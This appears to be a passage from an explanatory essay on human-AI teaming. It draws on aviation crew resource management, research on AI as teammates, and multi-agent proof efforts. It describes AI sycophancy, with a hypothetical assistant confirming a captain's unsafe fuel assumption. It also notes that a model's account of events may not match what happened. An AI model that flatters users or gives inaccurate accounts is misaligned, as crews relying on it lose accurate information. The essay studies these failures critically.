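A debrief with a software pilot would have to work differently. Suppose the navigator sent a new height limit late and the drone photographed a target from the wrong height. A human pilot could say, "I was waiting for you and didn't want to interrupt." A language model could produce the same sentence whether or not it described what had happened, so the crew should begin with the log. The navigator can then decide to send limits earlier. To change what the software does, somebody has to write an instruction, such as "ask if no limit has arrived one minute before the target", and replay the flight to check that it works.

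An AI system could also run the review. It could assemble a timeline in seconds and point out requests that nobody answered. But if it tends to agree with whoever is speaking, it may endorse the crew's first explanation and write it up convincingly.

### Challenging a confident machine

A junior officer can keep quiet out of fear of the captain's reaction, or out of a belief that someone with thousands more hours in the air is probably right. CRM addresses the fear by teaching captains to invite challenges. Many trainers now describe the aim as psychological safety, a shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study in which many first officers still hesitated to speak up in cockpits that lacked psychological safety.

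Software doesn't take offence, so fear of giving offence should be less of an obstacle to speaking up. Self-doubt may be a greater one, because a navigator who knows that the software is usually right has good reason to doubt their own judgment. Training that makes people feel free to speak does little for someone who has concluded that they must be mistaken. They also need a quick independent check, such as a second height reading, to test their judgment before deciding whether to object.

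People who work with an AI teammate still fear how other people will react if they challenge it. A navigator who halts a flight because the software seems wrong may have to explain the delay to a manager who chose the software. If the navigator was mistaken and gets a reprimand, the rest of the crew will learn to keep quiet.

Pilots' experience with older automation suggests that instruction alone won't be enough. Several airlines taught crews to verify changes to the flight computer and, when very busy, to fly manually instead of reprogramming it. Helmreich and colleagues reviewed observations of ordinary flights and found that a significant percentage of pilots did neither. They also cite research in which pilots from cultures with strong respect for authority, or a strong preference for rules, questioned automation less, while others were more willing to switch it off. This is consistent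 with people deferring to machines as they do to other people, but a preference for following rules would also explain it.

Pollitt and colleagues argue that crew resource management (CRM) should explicitly train crews to challenge and verify what AI systems tell them. They propose this as a future direction and don't cite a trial of such training. A trial should count correct and mistaken challenges separately, because a course that only made people challenge the AI more often would raise both.

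### When the machine agrees too easily

Language models can also fail in the junior officer's role through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear despite evidence to the contrary. If the captain of Flight 173 had asked a sycophantic assistant, "We're fine for another fifteen minutes, aren't we?", it might have said yes even with access to the fuel figures.

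Researchers suspected that agreeable AI made people worse at choosing ideas in the Procter & Gamble experiment, and that it made groups of language models compromise needlessly in Pappu and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a person objects.

To measure that, researchers have to separate good concessions from bad ones. Suppose a software pilot proposes heights for 100 targets and gets 80 right. The navigator objects to ten of the right heights and all 20 wrong ones would be too many to notice, so say ten of the wrong ones, and suggests the correct height whenever the software is wrong:

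| How the software responds | Wrong heights it corrects | Right heights it abandons | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 80 |
| Always gives way | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80 |
| Gives way half the time, at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 80 |
| Gives way mostly to good reasons | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 86 |

The last two versions change their answer equally often, but only one makes the navigator's objections useful. An instruction to "stand your ground" could turn the second version into the first, which would reduce sycophancy without helping the crew.

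Psychological safety applies only loosely to AI team members. If the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer agreement, the model learns to disagree less, whether or not it fears embarrassment. A captain's friendly manner removes a human colleague's reason for silence but doesn't change how the model was trained. The developer has to reward justified disagreement and test whether the model disagrees with users who are confidently wrong.

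People can make sycophancy less likely by asking questions that don't suggest an answer, such as "What is the height limit here?" instead of "The limit's 150, right?" Designers can also have the software record its own answer before it sees the navigator's. If the two differ, the software should show both, with the source of each figure. The navigator can still overrule the software, and the crew can check at the debrief which answer was right.

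## Is "teammate" the right model for an AI system?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system is more like a teammate or a tool. A crew that briefs its software pilot, reviews its log and lets it disagree with the navigator is treating the software as a teammate, since crews don't do this with a tool such as an altimeter. The distinction affects what designers build, because a teammate, unlike a tool, has to fit its work to other people's as well as do its own job well.

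### The case for the model

People readily treat computers as social partners. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) ran an experiment with 56 people, varying whether they shared an identity with a computer and whether they depended on it. Those who were told that they and the computer were interdependent came to see it as part of their team. Since a computer from the mid-1990s could produce that feeling, the feeling is weak evidence that a machine can do a teammate's work.

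Lyons and colleagues base their argument on what the work demands. A military pilot trusts an autopilot with their life but treats it as part of the controls. The same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot does one fixed task that the pilot can easily check, but a wingman has to act well in situations that nobody specified beforehand, so the pilot wants to know whether it will help when needed and whether it sees the same threats. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, people followed a route planner's advice to redirect a drone twice as often when they could see the reasons for it. That shows how much people want such information, though people can follow advice more often without getting better at judging when it is right.

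In a widely cited 2022 review, O'Neill and colleagues tried to define which machines count as teammates. According to *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023), the definition requires a machine to have a high degree of agency, communicate, convey its intentions, develop shared mental models with people, and be interdependent with them. A language-model agent that chooses its own steps, announces its plan and waits for the navigator's answer meets most of these conditions, although the matching games give reason to doubt that it develops a shared mental model. Berretta and colleagues object that the review focuses on what the machine can do and neglects the mutual support that makes a group a team.

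The teammate model is useful in practice mainly because it exposes needs that tests of a tool miss. The ACT-R pilot did well with software partners, and its weakness appeared only when people needed information from it at particular moments. A designer who had asked who needs what from whom, and when, would have looked for that weakness from the start. However, designers can ask this without the word "teammate", as they do in coactive design under the heading of interdependence.

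### Does a teammate need a mind or a stake?

In 2007, critics used research on human teams to argue against treating robots as teammates. They held that successful teammates need humanlike mental models and a sense of self, which robots lack. They concluded that robots may prove untrustworthy and that people will reject them from their teams, so designers should look for other ways to organise people and robots.

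The first step of this argument is doubtful because people already work well with partners whose minds are very different from theirs. The National Academies point out that humans and animals make good teams, and suggest that these may be a better comparison for human-AI teams than groups of people. A search dog reads its handler's behaviour without, as far as anyone knows, having a theory of what the handler believes. The drone laboratory's results also suggest that what a teammate does matters more than its inner states. The best crews worked with an experimenter who followed a script for passing on information at the right moments, although this experimenter was a person and a skilled pilot.

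The claim that machines lack mental models was easier to defend in 2007, before language models could describe a plan and predict a partner's intentions. These descriptions and predictions may not match what the model then does, but designers can test that directly without knowing what happens inside it. The prediction that people would reject AI teammates has not held up in general either. In Georganta and Ulfert's experiment, people behaved as trustingly towards an AI teammate as towards a human one.

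A human teammate also has something to lose. A pilot who will be on board has a strong reason to refuse an unsafe route, so the pilot's agreement is evidence that the route is safe. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed routes are unsafe, and the pilot refuses nine of those and none of the safe ones. One of the 91 accepted routes is then unsafe, so the risk on an accepted route is about 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for all proposed routes. If software accepts every route, the risk on an accepted route is still 10 percent.

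But software that refuses nine unsafe routes in ten gives the crew the same information, even though it has nothing to lose. It does lack a general reason to be careful. A pilot who wants to survive also has reason to avoid dangers that nobody has thought to test, whereas a good test record is evidence only about situations like those in the tests.

Software that does a teammate's work still can't be held accountable, because it has nothing at stake. After an accident, a pilot may have to explain the decision, lose a licence or face a court. A company can retrain or withdraw software, which may prevent another accident, but neither step holds the software to account. This doesn't rule out software as a team member, since a search dog isn't accountable either. But a person has to answer for whatever the software does, as the handler does for the dog.

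### Misled designers and blurred responsibility

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the teammate metaphor misleads designers and blurs responsibility. For example, a designer who thinks of cockpit software as a human pilot may give it a friendly voice that announces each change of altitude, when a number that stays on the screen would serve the crew better.

The National Academies committee shares this concern but keeps the word "teammate." It considers humanlike features misleading and wants AI systems to do what they do best, such as computing quickly and remembering a great deal. Lyons and colleagues likewise separate how human a machine seems from how much it decides for itself. People respond strongly to Paro, a companion robot shaped like a seal, as a social being even though it has no autonomy, while a warehouse cart can plan its own work without seeming social.

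The committee holds that calling an AI system a teammate does not make it humanlike or equal to people, reduce human control, or make the design less centred on its users, but these are opinions rather than research findings. The term is also risky because many designers will hear it and never read these qualifications. The committee lists it as an open question whether models of human teamwork suit human-AI teams.

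The objection about responsibility has some indirect support. In the pasteurisation experiment, people seemed to feel that they shared responsibility with a supposed colleague but not with a machine. If calling a machine a colleague creates the same feeling, the person may take less care, even though the machine cannot take on the responsibility they give up.

Responsibility also becomes unclear when many people contribute to a failure, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. Suppose the software pilot flies too low because the navigator sent an old height limit and because a recent update, which a manager approved, removed a warning about old limits. Saying "the team missed the target" would be true but wouldn't identify who should have prevented it. Calling the software a flight-control tool wouldn't either, and the photographer would depend just as much on the drone's height. The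 organisation has to decide before the flight who keeps the limits current, who approves updates and who can stop the drone. Each of these people also needs enough time and information to do the job, since a navigator with three seconds to veto a descent has only nominal responsibility for it.

### What changes when people hear the label

*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* studied 46 teams in a simulated task. All the members were people, but in two conditions the researchers led participants to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, the themes differed with what people believed about their team's make-up, including how they felt about their teammates and how the team worked together. Interviews don't show how much a belief changes a team's results, however, and the first drone-crew experiment, which used the same kind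 of deception, found almost no difference in mission scores.

These experiments compare a supposed machine with a person. Calling a known machine a "teammate" instead of a "tool" is a different change, and may not have the effect a designer intends. When written job scenarios introduced an AI as one or the other, people did not necessarily see it in that role. Those who did see it as a teammate reported more cohesion, but the researchers could not assign that perception, so feeling cohesion may have led people to see the AI as a teammate.

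*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) varied how much a machine does on its own, which designers often confuse with whether it is a teammate. In a simulation, 41 people each supervised four drones that looked for soldiers. The participants had to classify the soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a safe route for a convoy. Each person completed one mission at each of four levels of autonomy. The drones missed about one soldier in twelve. At the levels where they supplied labels, they also mislabelled about one in twelve of the soldiers they found.

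| Level | What the drones did | Targets correct | People who chose a wrong route | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found targets | 84.3% | 4 | 3.7 |
| Advice | Also suggested a label | 85.0% | 0 | 3.3 |
| Consent | Filled in the label for the person to confirm | 89.1% | 1 | 4.1 |
| Veto | Filed the label, which the person could change | 88.5% | 2 | 3.7 |

People identified targets better, with less stress and a lower workload, under consent and veto than under the other two levels. But they left more of the drones' labelling mistakes uncorrected under veto than under consent, and Rebensky and colleagues suspect this was due to complacency. Wrong routes were too rare for a useful comparison.

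Designers can learn the most from the contrast between advice and consent. The drones' labels were equally accurate at both levels, but the person had to enter the label under advice, while under consent it was already filled in. The messages also changed, from what a drone "thinks" a target is under advice to how it had "marked" the target under consent. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may have invited doubt. The experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the saved effort, but together these small changes made more difference than adding a suggestion to the manual system.

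In a study by Rebensky and colleagues, more autonomy did not make drones feel more like teammates. Ratings of how well the team coordinated stayed between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 4, and 10 to 20 percent of the answers were missing, perhaps because people saw no coordination to rate. The researchers concede that the drones may still have felt "tool-like". They found no significant difference in trust, but they had excluded six people with extreme trust or distrust scores, which could have hidden a difference.

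### Five kinds of human-AI team

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "human-AI team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led, and how messages flowed. Five types covered 42 of the experiments:

| Type | Experiments | How the members work | Example |
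|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI goes first and the person decides | Labelling pictures |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit | Photographing targets from a drone |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI through repeated exchanges, and neither can easily do the job alone | Cooking in Overcooked |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | Scoring goals in a football game with cars |
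| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | Agreeing on quiz answers |

A remedy for one type may not apply to another. In picture labelling, hiding an AI's answer until the person has given their own can reduce overreliance. In Overcooked, the AI has no answer to hide, and waiting for the other cook to commit would ruin the soup. Conversely, Hughes and Habli point out that a lesson from the football game about sharing the lead is hard to apply where one person always decides.

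Hughes and Habli's categories allow 96 combinations (4 × 2 × 4 × 3), but the experiments covered only 15. In 34 of the studies, one person worked with one AI. The AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in two. Much of what researchers call teaming is therefore advice. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition, requiring the AI to have unique capabilities and be more than a tool, would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments.

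They infer the limits on transfer from how the teams are organised, without comparing the same effect across team types. In research on human teams, interdependence mattered a great deal for cohesion but hardly at all for group goals, which suggests that some findings will transfer and others won't. One researcher coded the papers, and the classification covers only those with "human-AI team" in their title or keywords, so it omits many older studies of "human-autonomy teams". Even so, a designer who wants to use a result should first check who depended on whom in the experiment.

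### One researcher and dozens of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Dozens of agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote out every step in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the work. His mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". His larger contribution was probably the agents' working environment. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a research group there, describes the platform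 as open to people and AI agents working in parallel. It links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent could see which statements were ready to prove and which were already finished.

"Teamwork" describes the relations among the agents fairly well. Each agent's proof relied on results from others, and they coordinated their work through a shared record. The term fits Peng's role less well. He depended on the agents for the proof, but they needed him only to set priorities and provide a place to work, and he and the agents did little of the mutual monitoring and backup found in a good drone crew.

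He also did not supervise the agents the way an operator supervises an automated plant, by watching the process and stepping in when something goes wrong. Reading the proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 working days. Lean checked the reasoning instead, and another program confirmed that the theorem proved was the intended one, so people did not have to trust the agents' mathematics. Few jobs have such a check. The camera analysis that dropped 40 flights, for example, would have run without raising an error and still given the wrong answer.

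Peng's role was closest to management, because he set priorities and provided resources while others decided how to do the work. In Hughes and Habli's terms, he resembles an external manager, meaning a leader outside the team. None of their 54 experiments included one, and the largest group of AI members in those experiments had between five and seven. Experiments on human-AI teams therefore offer little direct guidance on how one person should manage dozens of agents.

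*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Peng's instructions may still have been necessary the first time, because the new agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the earlier proof. People made their decisions at the start instead, when they chose the milestones, roles and safety limits. Some of the encouragement was also automated, with software sending the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left.

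Other experiments suggest that agents still need some such structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved shared resources. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. In group food orders, the useful remedy was to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

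Companies may call such arrangements teams but organise them like a manager directing staff. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, for example, people set the strategy and Claude carries out the work. The comparison with management is also limited, because a human manager can hold an employee to account for ignoring a clear instruction. If one of the 999 helpers had damaged a system outside its test environment, the people who set its task, permissions and safeguards would have had to answer for it.
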